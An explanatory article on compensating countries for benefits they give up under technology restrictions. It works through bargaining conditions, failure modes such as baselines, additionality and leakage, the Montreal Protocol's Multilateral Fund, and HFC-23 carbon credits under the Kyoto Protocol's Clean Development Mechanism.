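# Compensating countries for the benefits they give up when a technology is restricted

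## How a payment can make restraint acceptable

Some technologies do harm far from where people use them, and governments have tried to restrict several of them by treaty. The best-known are ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear weapons and greenhouse-gas emissions. More recently, people have debated limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

A restriction seldom affects all countries equally. A country that industrialised early has usually used the technology for decades and can afford to replace it, while a country still building its first refrigerator factories or power stations gives up benefits it has not yet had. Treaties have therefore often come with side payments, which are money, goods or access that a country receives so that joining leaves it no worse off. In return, the country practises restraint, meaning that it does not build, use or export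 the technology, or does so less than it otherwise would.

A restriction whose benefits to the world far exceed the losses it causes can still fail, because the countries that lose from it can refuse to sign. A legislature can ban a chemical over the objections of the firms that make it, but nobody has that power over states. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Scott Barrett (1999) concludes that environmental treaties have to be self-enforcing, meaning that every member must find it in its own interest to join and comply, since no third party will make it do either. Most treaties fail this test and change behaviour very little, according to Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*. Side payments are one way to make joining worthwhile for a country that would otherwise lose, and they may be indispensable. *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, by Kennard, Krainin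 and Ramsay, uses a bargaining model to show that without side payments, cooperation between states almost always leaves some possible gains unclaimed.

### The acceptance condition

Suppose a country would have gained $10 billion more from the restricted technology than it will gain from the best permitted substitute. That $10 billion is its forgone benefit. Part of it, say $4 billion, is incremental cost, the extra expense of doing the same job with the permitted technology, such as new machinery, more expensive chemicals and retraining. The other $6 billion is lost growth, exports or power, which is a real loss even though nobody is billed for it.

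A payer who covers only the incremental cost therefore leaves this country 6 short. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries help poorer ones give up ozone-depleting chemicals, pays on roughly this basis. A country that could wreck the agreement by refusing can ask for much more than 10, and anything it gets above its forgone benefit is payment for that power.

Whether a country joins depends on more than the payment. It joins if

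P + V + X ≥ B

where P is the payment, V the country's own gain from the wider restraint that its joining secures, X the cost of staying outside, and B its forgone benefit. The payers agree only if P is below G, their own gain from the country's restraint. So there is room for a deal when B − V − X, the least the country will take, is smaller than G. Engel, Pagiola and Wunder (2008), in *Designing payments for environmental services in theory and practice*, give the same two limits for paying farmers and loggers to keep forests. The payment has to exceed what the landholder would gain by clearing the land, and it has to be less than the forest's value to the people paying.

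Suppose B = 10, G = 30, and V and X are both zero. Both sides would accept any payment from 10 to 30. The payers keep the whole surplus of 20 if the payment is 10, and the country gets all of it if the payment is 30. Bargaining alone determines the payment within this range. If someone then invents a good substitute and B falls to 3, the lowest payment the country would accept also falls to 3. If the members also announce that they will stop trading with outsiders, and this would cost the country 4, then X is 4, which exceeds B, and the country joins without payment.

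Real cases mix these terms. India had been planning to expand its output of ozone-depleting chemicals, but it joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, when it had a promise of payment and faced a shrinking export market, according to *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* from Inside Climate News.

V is usually smaller than it looks, because a country that will enjoy the others' restraint anyway gains little by adding its own (the free-rider problem). One remedy is to make the others' restraint depend on the country's joining. The European Community tried this in 1992, when it offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax on condition that the other industrialised countries did the same. They refused, and it dropped the tax (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found in two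 different models that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. He adds in the 1999 article that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because large gains call for stiff penalties against free riders, and threats of stiff penalties are hard to make credible.

That difficulty limits X too. Carrying out an exclusion threat, such as a trade ban or a cut in supplies, normally hurts the countries that make it, so the threatened government may doubt that they will follow through. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders was believable because production of the chemicals would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty, and members gained by preventing that. They never had to impose the ban. Barrett doubts that a trade ban would work as well for greenhouse gases, since almost every traded good involves some emissions and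 the amount is hard to work out. X also depends on the country's outside option, the best it can do without the agreement. If a capable supplier has also stayed out, exclusion hurts the country much less.

There is rarely only one payer. If thirty countries each gain 1 from the restraint, their joint gain is 30, but none would pay 10 alone and each would like the others to pay. This is why Barrett claims that where an agreement depends on credible threats, compensating payments by themselves have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation can last. In the Montreal Protocol, he argues, payments replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with that of getting them to pay poor countries to cut theirs, so the rich countries still had to keep each other paying.

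### Fairness beside bargaining

In the example, the country that joined without payment ends up 3 worse off than if nobody had proposed the treaty. It signed because refusing would have left it 4 worse off. Engel and colleagues note that people who freely enter a payment scheme are presumably no worse off, since they could have declined, but that this can't be presumed when participation isn't voluntary. A threat can even bring about a restriction whose losses exceed its gains. With B = 32, G = 30 and X = 4, a payment of 28 is enough to bring the country in, and the two sides together lose 2.

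Barrett argues that sanctions are acceptable against free riders, but not against countries that have no interest in what is being protected, and that paying developing countries' compliance costs made the Montreal threat "fair". He writes in the 2008 article that blunt trade restrictions in support of an unfair climate agreement would lack legitimacy and might only provoke retaliation.

Another argument for compensation is that rich countries released most of the gases that thinned the ozone layer and warmed the climate, and grew rich partly by doing so. If a poorer country has to forgo the same growth without compensation, it bears the loss for a danger that others created. Whalley (1994), in *Compensation or Retaliation*, framed the dispute as whether developing countries should receive compensation for conservation that holds back their growth or face sanctions if they refuse to conserve.

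Whether clearing a forest counts as doing harm or as ceasing to provide a service depends on how property rights are defined, as Engel and colleagues observe. The usual objection to compensation, that polluters should pay for their pollution and that paying them to stop rewards the harm, assumes that they have no right to pollute. Payments for environmental services instead follow the principle that the beneficiary pays, and they appeal most where the people managing the land are poor. The historical argument fits harms that accumulate, such as carbon in the air, better than it fits nuclear weapons, where much of the danger lies in the next state to acquire them. The complaint about nuclear weapons is that the states that already have them keep them.

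Which countries should be paid also depends on whether the aim is fairness or striking a bargain. A bargainer pays nothing to a country when a threat is enough, and pays generously when a country can spoil the deal. It also has no reason to pay a small, poor country whose restraint is worth less to the payers than the benefit that country gives up. On the fairness argument, each of these countries should receive about the benefit it gives up if the agreement binds it, and the country that can spoil the deal should get no more than that.

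### How payments for restraint fail

A payer has to measure restraint against a baseline, an estimate of what the country would have done without the payment. The country knows its own plans and costs better than the payer does, and is therefore tempted to exaggerate the baseline. *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* treats a treaty between developed and developing countries as a contract and examines how private knowledge of costs affects the design of the transfers. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, allowed Russia to emit as much as it had in its base year, although by 2005 its emissions were 28.7 per cent lower. Barrett reads the surplus allowance, known as "hot air", as Russia's reason for taking part. If other countries met their targets by buying it, global emissions might not fall at all.

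Even with an honest baseline, a payment can lack additionality, which means that the restraint would have happened without it. Schemes that offer a low, uniform rate are prone to this problem, Engel and colleagues explain, because they attract landholders for whom conservation costs little or nothing. The forest these landholders keep is still worth keeping, but the money paid to them is no longer available to protect forest under threat.

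Displacement, which the environmental literature calls leakage, happens when restricted activity moves elsewhere. A landholder may clear a different plot instead. It also happens through prices, because less farmland in one place raises the price of crops and makes clearing more profitable in another. The same can happen with a manufactured technology if a country outside the agreement takes over the orders. In the example, if a third of the activity reappears abroad, the payers' gain drops from 30 to 20. The country still forgoes a benefit of 10, so its price stays at 10.

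Payment can also encourage the activity it is meant to prevent. An owner may expand a harmful activity, or threaten to, in order to be paid for stopping. Carbon credits for destroying the industrial gas HFC-23 gave factories this kind of incentive. Using a baseline from before the scheme was designed partly guards against this.

The economist Bård Harstad (2011), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, shows that payments for restraint can fail for reasons other than greed. His model has one owner of a forest and one buyer who values it standing more than the owner values it felled. If they meet only once, any price between the two values produces a deal. If they can meet again, the deal breaks down. If the buyer were certain to pay next year, the owner would leave the trees alone and wait. But a buyer who knows that the owner will wait has no reason to pay this year. The result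 is either no payment and certain felling, or a stand-off in which the buyer pays and the owner fells only with some probability.

In the example, suppose the forest is worth 10 to the owner if felled and 30 to the buyer if left standing, the price is 20, and both sides value next year's money at nine tenths of this year's. Harstad's model, without the costs of guarding the forest, then implies that the buyer pays with a probability of one in nine each year, and that the owner fells the forest with a probability of one in six in a year without payment. The forest is eventually felled four times in seven, although both sides would have gained from a sale. Having more potential buyers makes the outcome worse, since each can hope that another will pay. The result depends on the assumption that the owner names the price. A single buyer with some bargaining power and no cost of negotiating would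 buy at once and at a low price.

Either side can also break its word. Suppose the forgone benefit of 10 accrues at 1 a year for ten years, the payers gain 3 a year, and they hand over 20 at the start. The country can take the money and resume the activity in the second year. Engel and colleagues make this criticism of rural development projects that deliver their benefits up front in the hope of better behaviour later, because if it does not come, "there is no recourse". If the money is promised for later, the country has to worry that it won't arrive, since no one can compel a government to pay. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein, whose article *Side Payments in World Politics* deals with what could make such promises credible, expects countries to discount them for this reason.

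Paying in instalments reduces what each side can lose. Suppose the payers use results-based payment, giving 2 at the end of each year after checking that the country has held back. If they default, the country has lost one year's forgone benefit, which is 1. The payers never pay for restraint they did not get. A side that cheats also risks losing its gain from the next year. In *When do side payments between countries generate positive results*, Princeton SPIA's summary of his article, Kapstein recommends thinking of side payments as a "flow" and expects each payment to be small as a result.

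Instalments protect the recipient less where restraint is hard to reverse. A state that has dismantled a programme and lost its engineers cannot quickly restart it if the payer misses an instalment. Instalments also do not resolve the stand-off between owner and buyer. The published version of Harstad's paper, *The market for conservation and other hostages* (2016), concludes that leasing is inefficient for much the same reasons as outright sale, and does better than sale only where the owner gains a lot from using the resource and the buyer would find it expensive to protect.

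Instalments also have to continue for as long as the restraint does. Harstad (2022), in *The Conservation Multiplier*, points out that this puts a donor at a disadvantage against a lobby, which pays only once to have a hectare cleared, while the donor must pay every year to keep it forested. Elections add to the disadvantage because a government that expects to lose office puts little value on payments its successor will collect. If it expects the successor to fell the forest anyway, it has even less reason to spare it now. Harstad suggests that donors can sometimes do better by earmarking the money for the general public, since a party then has a reason to care about future payments even if it will be in opposition when they arrive. The drawback is that a government in power may be more easily persuaded by money it can spend as it likes.

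## The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

Donor governments have financed the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund in instalments since 1991, renewing it every three years. They had pledged about $5.1 billion by 2025, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The protocol is a 1987 treaty on chemicals that thin the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. The most important of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put into refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and aerosol cans, and used to clean electronics.

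### The London bargain

The 1987 treaty gave developing countries extra time but no money, and neither India nor China signed it. Together they had more than a third of the world's people but used only a few per cent of its CFCs. Both were building industries that would use more, and Chinese factories were already making millions of refrigerators a year. The treaty would have let a developing country raise its use to 0.3 kilograms a person during a ten-year delay. If India and China had both reached that limit, they would have used about 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the whole world used in 1986. The rich countries therefore had a great deal to gain if India and China limited their use.

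At a conference in London in March 1989, China and India argued that rich countries had released nearly all the CFCs in the atmosphere and should pay for replacing them. China asked for an international fund. India also wanted the technology for making substitutes, because a handful of Western companies controlled it, and wanted its own obligations to depend on receiving both the money and the technology. The United States opposed a new fund until shortly before the treaty's members met in London in June 1990, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. In *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, an evaluation for the World Bank, Kelly (2004) traces the fund to developing countries' dissatisfaction with a treaty that had no means of helping them comply.

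The London Amendment of 1990 created a fund to "meet all agreed incremental costs" of compliance. The word "agreed" meant that a recipient could not decide alone which costs the fund would cover. Contributions had to be additional to existing aid. The United States also got its safeguard, a sentence stating that the arrangement does not prejudge what countries might agree on other environmental problems.

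The first budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined, which in practice meant India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the budget rose to $240 million. Split evenly, the increase was about four cents per person in each country, so it probably wasn't enough on its own to persuade them to join. The promise of continued funding was probably worth more to them. China has since received more than $1 billion.

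### The terms for developing countries

Article 5 countries, named after the article that sets out their special terms, are developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person. Because the threshold is based on chemical use rather than income, some fairly wealthy countries qualify, including Kuwait and Bahrain, which have recently held recipients' seats on the Fund's governing committee.

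Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996. Article 5 countries could increase their use until 1999, when they had to freeze it at its average level for 1995 to 1997, and they had until 2010 to stop. This grace period was itself a large form of compensation, although no donor had to fund it. It let factories use their existing machinery until it wore out, and it gave companies in rich countries time to develop substitutes and bring down their price.

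India's demand for conditions was partly met. Under the amended Article 5, developing countries' compliance "will depend upon" finance and technology from rich countries. A country that has done everything practicable, and still cannot comply because the help fell short, can notify the treaty's secretariat. The members must then consider the case at their next meeting, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against the country before then. The country does not gain a right to stop complying, since the members decide what happens next. But linking compliance to aid gives donors a reason to provide the aid they promised.

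Recipients also got half the votes on the Fund's Executive Committee, which has seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group, so either group can block the other. Members of the treaty have always preferred to keep negotiating rather than vote. In 2026, a dispute over committee seats raised the possibility of a vote that would have been the first in the Protocol's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

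### How the Fund works out a grant

The official list of incremental costs, which the members agreed on in 1992, covers three groups. Chemical producers can claim for converting a plant or closing it early. Manufacturers that use the chemicals can claim for new equipment, patents, retraining, adapting the technology and more expensive raw materials. For owners of finished equipment, the list covers replacing it early and recycling old chemicals. Reviewers have to choose the most cost-effective option and account for any savings from the change.

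The current rules deal mostly with HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate strongly. The treaty's members agreed to limit them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, and in December 2024 the committee settled most of the rules for paying for these limits (Multilateral Fund, 2025).

A hypothetical factory makes 400,000 refrigerators a year and puts 100 grams of an HFC in each, or 40 tonnes in all. Its owner wants to switch to isobutane, which hardly warms the climate but is flammable, so the factory needs new filling machines, gas detectors and better ventilation. The equipment costs $600,000, but $150,000 of that is for automation unrelated to the new gas. Reviewers exclude the automation as an upgrade, just as they would exclude machinery for extra output, which leaves $450,000.

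The factory may also face higher running costs, for example because compressors for the new gas are more expensive. The Fund pays a limited allowance for these costs, based on a year's use of the old chemical, rather than covering them for the life of the factory. The allowance for household refrigerators is $5.75 per kilogram, so 40,000 kilograms adds $230,000 and brings the claim to $680,000.

Next the reviewers compare the claim with a cost-effectiveness threshold, the most that the Fund will normally pay for each kilogram of the chemical that a factory gives up. The threshold for household refrigerators is $13.76, which limits the grant to $550,400. The committee used the same dollar figure in 1995 for factories giving up CFCs, so it has lost much of its value to inflation.

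The Fund then deducts for foreign ownership, because it exists to help developing countries, not shareholders in rich ones. It also deducts for substantial exports to rich countries, whose customers can pay for the change. If investors from rich countries own a quarter of this factory and a fifth of its output goes to rich countries, proportional deductions reduce the grant to $330,240.

| Step | Change | Running total |
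|---|---:|---:|
| Equipment | | $600,000 |
| Leave out the automation | −$150,000 | $450,000 |
| Add the operating allowance | +$230,000 | $680,000 |
| Apply the threshold of $13.76 per kg | −$129,600 | $550,400 |
| Deduct 25% for foreign ownership | −$137,600 | $412,800 |
| Deduct 20% for exports to rich countries | −$82,560 | $330,240 |

If the factory's extra running costs really are $230,000, it and its owners must pay about $500,000 themselves, although $150,000 of that is for automation they wanted. A wholly locally owned firm that sold only in its own country would have received $550,400.

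Small factories get better rates because they spread the cost of the same safety equipment over fewer refrigerators. In commercial refrigeration the threshold is $16.50 per kilogram, and it rises by 32 per cent, to $21.78, for firms that use no more than 15 tonnes a year. Firms that make more than 40,000 units a year or are partly owned by a multinational corporation do not qualify.

Countries without factories still have to train technicians and customs officers, and they receive a lump sum. A country that used 14 tonnes a year to service equipment gets $135,000 for meeting the first target, a cut of 10 per cent. One that used 350 tonnes gets $360,000. If each cut its use by a tenth, the smaller user would get about $96 per kilogram cut and the larger about $10, while countries above 360 tonnes normally get at most $5.10. Small countries still complain that the lump sums are too low. Cuba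 argued in 2026 that fixed costs are a greater burden for them, and the treaty's experts accepted that the sums would leave little for anything beyond fixed costs and training.

### What the Fund leaves out

The Fund does not compensate countries for higher consumer prices, slower growth, or factories they might have built later. It does not pay for capacity that firms installed after a cut-off date, which for HFCs is the start of 2020 in most developing countries and the start of 2024 in a second group that includes India. It also does not pay for chemicals that very hot countries still use under a special exemption.

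Cut-off dates stop firms from building factories just to be paid to convert them, but the dates for HFCs were set late. A company that opened an HFC production line in 2019, three years after the Kigali Amendment, can still apply for funding, and companies in the second group of countries had seven years after the amendment to open one. The committee has also chosen to pay some firms twice. Many factories switched from CFCs to HFCs with the Fund's help, and they can now claim for the move away from HFCs on the same terms as factories that have never had a grant. This is fair to the factories, which did what the treaty required, but donors are paying again because the first substitute turned out to be unsuitable.

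Chemical producers come closest to being compensated for everything they give up. The HFC rules allow them to claim lost profits when they close a plant or cut its output, and compensation for workers who lose their jobs. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China's CFC producers $150 million, and India's $82 million, to close down in stages by 2010. A producer that closes has no new product to sell, so paying only for conversion would have left it with a heavy loss and a strong reason to resist.

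The Fund now pays out most of its money in instalments under countrywide plans. A government must report on how it used one instalment before it can request the next. The Fund also spends up to $30,000 per check to verify the figures of some small countries.

### What the money achieved

By 2025 the Fund had approved about $4.5 billion and paid out $3.9 billion of it. The Fund reports 10,584 projects in 144 countries as of June 2026, 86 per cent of them complete. Developing countries have phased out CFCs, apart from a few exempted uses. They have until 2030 to finish phasing out HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons), which replaced CFCs in some products and deplete ozone less. Countries have together phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office.

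The Fund credits its projects with ending 510,094 tonnes of consumption and production, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. The approved funding comes to about $8.80 for each of these weighted kilograms. The cost per kilogram kept out of the air is higher, because the total counts a kilogram twice if a developing country both made and used it. But the $8.80 also includes money spent on HFCs, which don't harm ozone and so add nothing to the total.

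The Fund's climate figure needs more caution. The Fund reports having avoided greenhouse gases at a cost of 7 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. This is consistent with dividing about $3.6 billion by 51.1 billion tonnes, the estimated total emissions that developing countries avoided between 1995 and 2021. That calculation credits the Fund with every tonne, as though no developing country would have cut anything without its money. The Fund also gives a much smaller estimate, 2.2 billion tonnes, for the earlier level of chemical use that its projects ended. Using that estimate, the cost would be about $1.60 per tonne, which is still low by the standards of climate policy.

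Outside evaluators have judged the Fund favourably. A review by the consultancy ICF, commissioned by the treaty's members, concluded in 2012 that the Fund had been effective in helping developing countries comply. MOPAN, a network of donor governments that assesses international organisations, reached a similar view in 2019, though it found the Fund weak in areas such as gender. Both evaluators mainly examined whether the Fund did its job well, rather than the harder question of whether countries would have complied without it.

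### Other reasons to comply

Substitutes for CFCs became available sooner and cost less than most people expected. Some electronics companies found that they could stop cleaning circuit boards with CFCs and saved money. DuPont, an American company and the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. DuPont and its competitors were developing patented replacements that would sell at higher prices, so they stood to gain from a treaty that closed the market for the old chemicals everywhere. As factories in rich countries switched to the replacements, the makers of compressors and other parts did too, and a refrigerator factory in a developing country would eventually have had trouble buying parts for the old design.

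The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also had to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. Members considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, chiefly electronics, but later dropped the idea as impractical. The possibility alarmed exporters like South Korea, which joined in 1992. Although the treaty classes South Korea as a developing country, it went through the phase-out without asking the Fund to pay.

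India and China were better placed to ignore the ban. They produced their own CFCs, had huge markets at home, and could have traded with each other. They stayed out even though the ban was in the treaty from the start, then joined within two years of being offered money. This is the best evidence that payment mattered to their decision, but the timing isn't conclusive, because the ban only began to restrict trade in the same years, when it closed members' markets to CFCs from India and other non-members. Other developing countries signed without needing either inducement. Mexico, for example, ratified in 1988, before the fund existed.

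Russia and its neighbours provide better evidence of what the money did once a country had joined. They were already members, but they could not apply to the Multilateral Fund because they did not count as developing countries. Their economies collapsed after 1990, and several of them, including Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, missed the 1996 phase-out deadline. They completed the phase-out later, with help from another international fund, the Global Environment Facility, and under restrictions that the other members placed on their exports of the chemicals. In 1996 they were bound by the same treaty as the other members and had access to the same substitutes, but they lacked the money to convert and governments that functioned well enough to make it happen.

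The Fund probably affected how soon and how reliably most countries gave up CFCs more than whether they did. Without it, India and China may well have stayed out of the Protocol for several more years. The payments could be modest because the substitutes were good. If refrigerators had cost twice as much without CFCs, a fund that paid only for conversion would not have been nearly enough.

The members can still use exclusion to penalize a member that does not comply. In 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other members, the first time they had done so to any member.

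### Illegal production in China

CFC-11, which factories used mainly to make insulating foam, should have declined in the atmosphere at a steady or increasing rate after 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed sharply. Global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, more than leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could plausibly explain. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam businesses, and 18 of them across ten provinces said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative.

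In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, using air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the rise came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The source of the remainder is less certain because the stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of the world.

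Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and shut down the illegal plants they found. The emissions then fell quickly. By 2019, global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year below their peak, and those from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year.

The Fund had paid China's CFC producers to close and had sent auditors to check that they did. But auditors visit the plants they know about, and the new production came from undeclared plants. Firms may also have been tempted to keep using the banned chemical because the Fund covers the higher price of a substitute for only a limited period, while the banned chemical can stay cheaper for decades. After the grant runs out, a government has to enforce the ban by inspecting its own firms and prosecuting violators.

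Air measurements helped catch the cheating, and the Fund now pays for more of them. In June 2026 it set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in regional monitoring and approved another $1.8 million to keep three stations running, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). But when the Protocol's full membership met in November 2026, it could not agree on arrangements for countries that might host new stations. A station can reveal its host's violations as well as those of neighbouring countries. Possible hosts were worried about legal liability and control of their data, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

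### The Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment has the same structure as the original bargain. Rich countries started cutting their HFC use in 2019. Most developing countries, including China, froze theirs in 2024 and must cut it by 10 per cent in 2029 and by 80 per cent in 2045. India, Pakistan and several hot countries in the Middle East have a later schedule, with a freeze in 2028 and a final cut of 85 per cent in 2047. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment by November 2026. The amendment's ban on trade with outsiders does not begin until 2033, so most of them joined long before the ban could hurt them.

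World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). In developing countries the fall had already begun in 2023. Some of the fall is surely early success, but part of it may come from producers having inflated their earlier output. The limits for China and most other developing countries depend on how much they produced and used from 2020 to 2022, well after the amendment was agreed, so producers had a reason to keep output high in those years and let it drop afterwards.

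The baseline is generous for another reason. It adds to a country's average HFC use an allowance equal to 65 per cent of its old HCFC limit, because negotiators expected HFCs to replace some HCFCs. Suppose a country's HFC use averaged 100 and its HCFC limit was 60, both measured by their effect on the climate. Its baseline is then 139, and its first target, a 10 per cent cut, still lets it use 125, a quarter more than its earlier average. The Fund partly recognises this problem by adding 20 per cent to a small country's lump sum if the country promises to cut its actual average use by 10 per cent.

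The members asked the committee to write the cost rules for HFCs within two years of the 2016 amendment, but it took eight. The committee still hasn't decided how much of each country's HFC use the Fund will eventually help to remove, and has put off the decision until its last meeting of 2029. A manufacturer planning a conversion in the 2030s therefore can't be sure how much of it the Fund will support.

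### The 2027–2029 budget

The members agreed on a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to the conference report quoted in Climate Citizen's *Montreal Protocol continues to deliver on ozone reduction and climate* (2024). The Fund has not been able to spend all of this in time. By October 2026 it had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries, but these totaled only $174.5 million.

The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a body of outside experts, estimates how much money the fund needs for each new period. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) put the figure at $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. When the members discussed this in Bangkok in July 2026, Australia and the United States objected that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed. New Zealand complained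 that overestimates led to large sums being carried over. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted estimates based on what countries actually use. TEAP had measured the cuts from the official baselines, which are often higher than actual use. It had also assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it, and it conceded to Japan that this was optimistic.

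China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon replied that their needs were growing and that the budget should match the experts' figure. Several countries wanted the estimate to include more, such as digital tools and the recovery of old refrigerants. TEAP later lowered its range slightly, to between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica.

On 7 November 2026 the members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the next three years. Only $360 million is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier contributions. The total is more than a quarter below the previous budget and little more than half of the lowest estimate. The Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate, but EcoPortal reports that many delegates thought it was too little to meet the period's needs.

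The donors' case is strong for past years, since this much unspent money is hard to explain if the earlier estimates were right. It is weaker for the years ahead, because India's HFC freeze starts in 2028, the first real cut in HFCs comes in 2029, and HCFCs must be phased out by 2030. Slow spending can also mean that a country lacks engineers, suppliers or an approved plan, rather than that it needs less help. In 2025 the committee asked for a study of the trouble factories were having getting alternative refrigerants and parts.

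The Fund has started to make loans as well as grants. In June 2026 it approved $21.9 million for a revolving fund in Thailand and $22.3 million for one shared by Colombia, Ghana and Jordan. Borrowers use the money to buy more efficient cooling equipment, and their repayments finance further loans. After eight years the capital goes back to the Fund. Lending allows the same donor money to finance more purchases, but it suits equipment that pays for itself through lower electricity bills and does little for a factory whose new refrigerant just costs more.

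The United States is the largest donor, with an assessed share of about 22 per cent, but its support has become uncertain. In July 2025 Congress passed a package of spending cuts that allowed the White House to take back tens of millions of dollars connected with the Protocol, much of it meant for the Fund (Schonhardt 2025, *Congress puts Montreal Protocol funding on the chopping block*). In the same week House Republicans published a spending bill for 2026 with no money for the Protocol. *House bill for State Department funding guts climate programs* (Davidson 2025) reported that nobody expected the country to leave the treaty. American delegates were still bargaining over the budget in Bangkok a year later, and called TEAP's scenarios "maximalist".

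The American share of the new money for 2027–2029, at 22 per cent, would be about $79 million. If the United States did not pay, the other donors would have to replace that money or let the programme shrink. Developing countries that then missed their targets could invoke the clause they won in London and notify the secretariat that they had not received the promised help.

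## Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

The Multilateral Fund bases its grants on a factory's costs. Under the Kyoto Protocol, buyers in rich countries instead paid some chemical factories in developing countries by the tonne for destroying HFC-23, at a price that did not depend on the factories' costs.

Factories that make HCFC-22, a common refrigerant for air conditioners and a raw material for Teflon, also produce an unwanted gas, HFC-23. Making 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 produces between 1.5 and 4 tonnes of HFC-23. Factories in developing countries used to release this gas into the air, where it lasts for more than 200 years. The Kyoto Protocol's accounting rules count one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and later estimates of its warming effect are higher. An incinerator can destroy nearly all of it.

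The protocol put no limits on developing countries' emissions, but they could take part through its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). A project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another gas, that it kept out of the air. A government or company in a rich country could buy the credit and emit a tonne more. Outside auditors checked the projects' records, and the CDM's Executive Board issued the credits. The protocol required the reductions to be additional, meaning that they would not have happened without the project. Negotiators had expected the money to go mainly to cleaner energy, but by January 2008 HFC-23 projects had earned 55 per cent of all credits issued. There were only 19 of these projects, most of them in China and India.

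### What the waste was worth

Michael Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, worked out what a typical factory could earn. For each tonne of HCFC-22, with credits at €10, the sum looks like this:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Waste gas | 3% of 1 tonne | 0.03 tonnes |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 0.03 × 11,700 | 351 tonnes |
| Income from credits | 351 × €10 | €3,510 |
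| Cost of destroying the gas | 0.03 × €2,950 | €89 |
| Left for the factory | €3,510 − €89 | €3,421 |

A tonne of the refrigerant sold for about €1,600, while the credits for destroying the HFC-23 produced with it were worth more than twice as much. Destroying the HFC-23 cost about 25 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and buyers paid roughly 40 times that for the credits.

Wara had first made the comparison for the whole industry in *Nature* in 2007. According to Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), he found that rich countries had spent billions of dollars on these credits, although fixing a factory cost only a couple of million. In the 2008 article, he estimated that destroying all of the developing world's HFC-23 would cost about $31 million a year. The factories expected to earn about 80 million credits a year, which would bring in €400 million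 at €5 each and €1.6 billion at €20.

Mark Trexler, a carbon-market expert, told Marketplace that it was unfair to blame the Kyoto Protocol. He said its designers had expected the United States to take part, and that American demand would have led the market to move beyond such cheap projects to more expensive ones. That demand probably would have had this effect, but it would also have raised the price of every credit, including those for HFC-23.

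The cheapest remedy was a law requiring factories to burn the gas, which most producers in rich countries already did voluntarily. But a government that passed such a law risked making its factories ineligible for credits, because the reductions would no longer count as additional. China instead taxed the credit income at 65 per cent. According to Wara, the resulting fund held more than $2 billion by 2008, none of which had been spent. The tax also weakened the incentive to make refrigerant just for the credits. At €10 a credit, a Chinese factory kept about €1,230 of the €3,510, which is less than the refrigerant sold for. Wara calculated that making refrigerant for the credits alone would become profitable again above €15 a credit. Credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

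### Evidence that factories made more waste

The Executive Board knew about this danger and admitted only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. A factory could earn credits only on output up to its highest annual level in those years, and the waste rate it could claim was capped at its lowest annual rate in those years or 3 per cent, whichever was lower.

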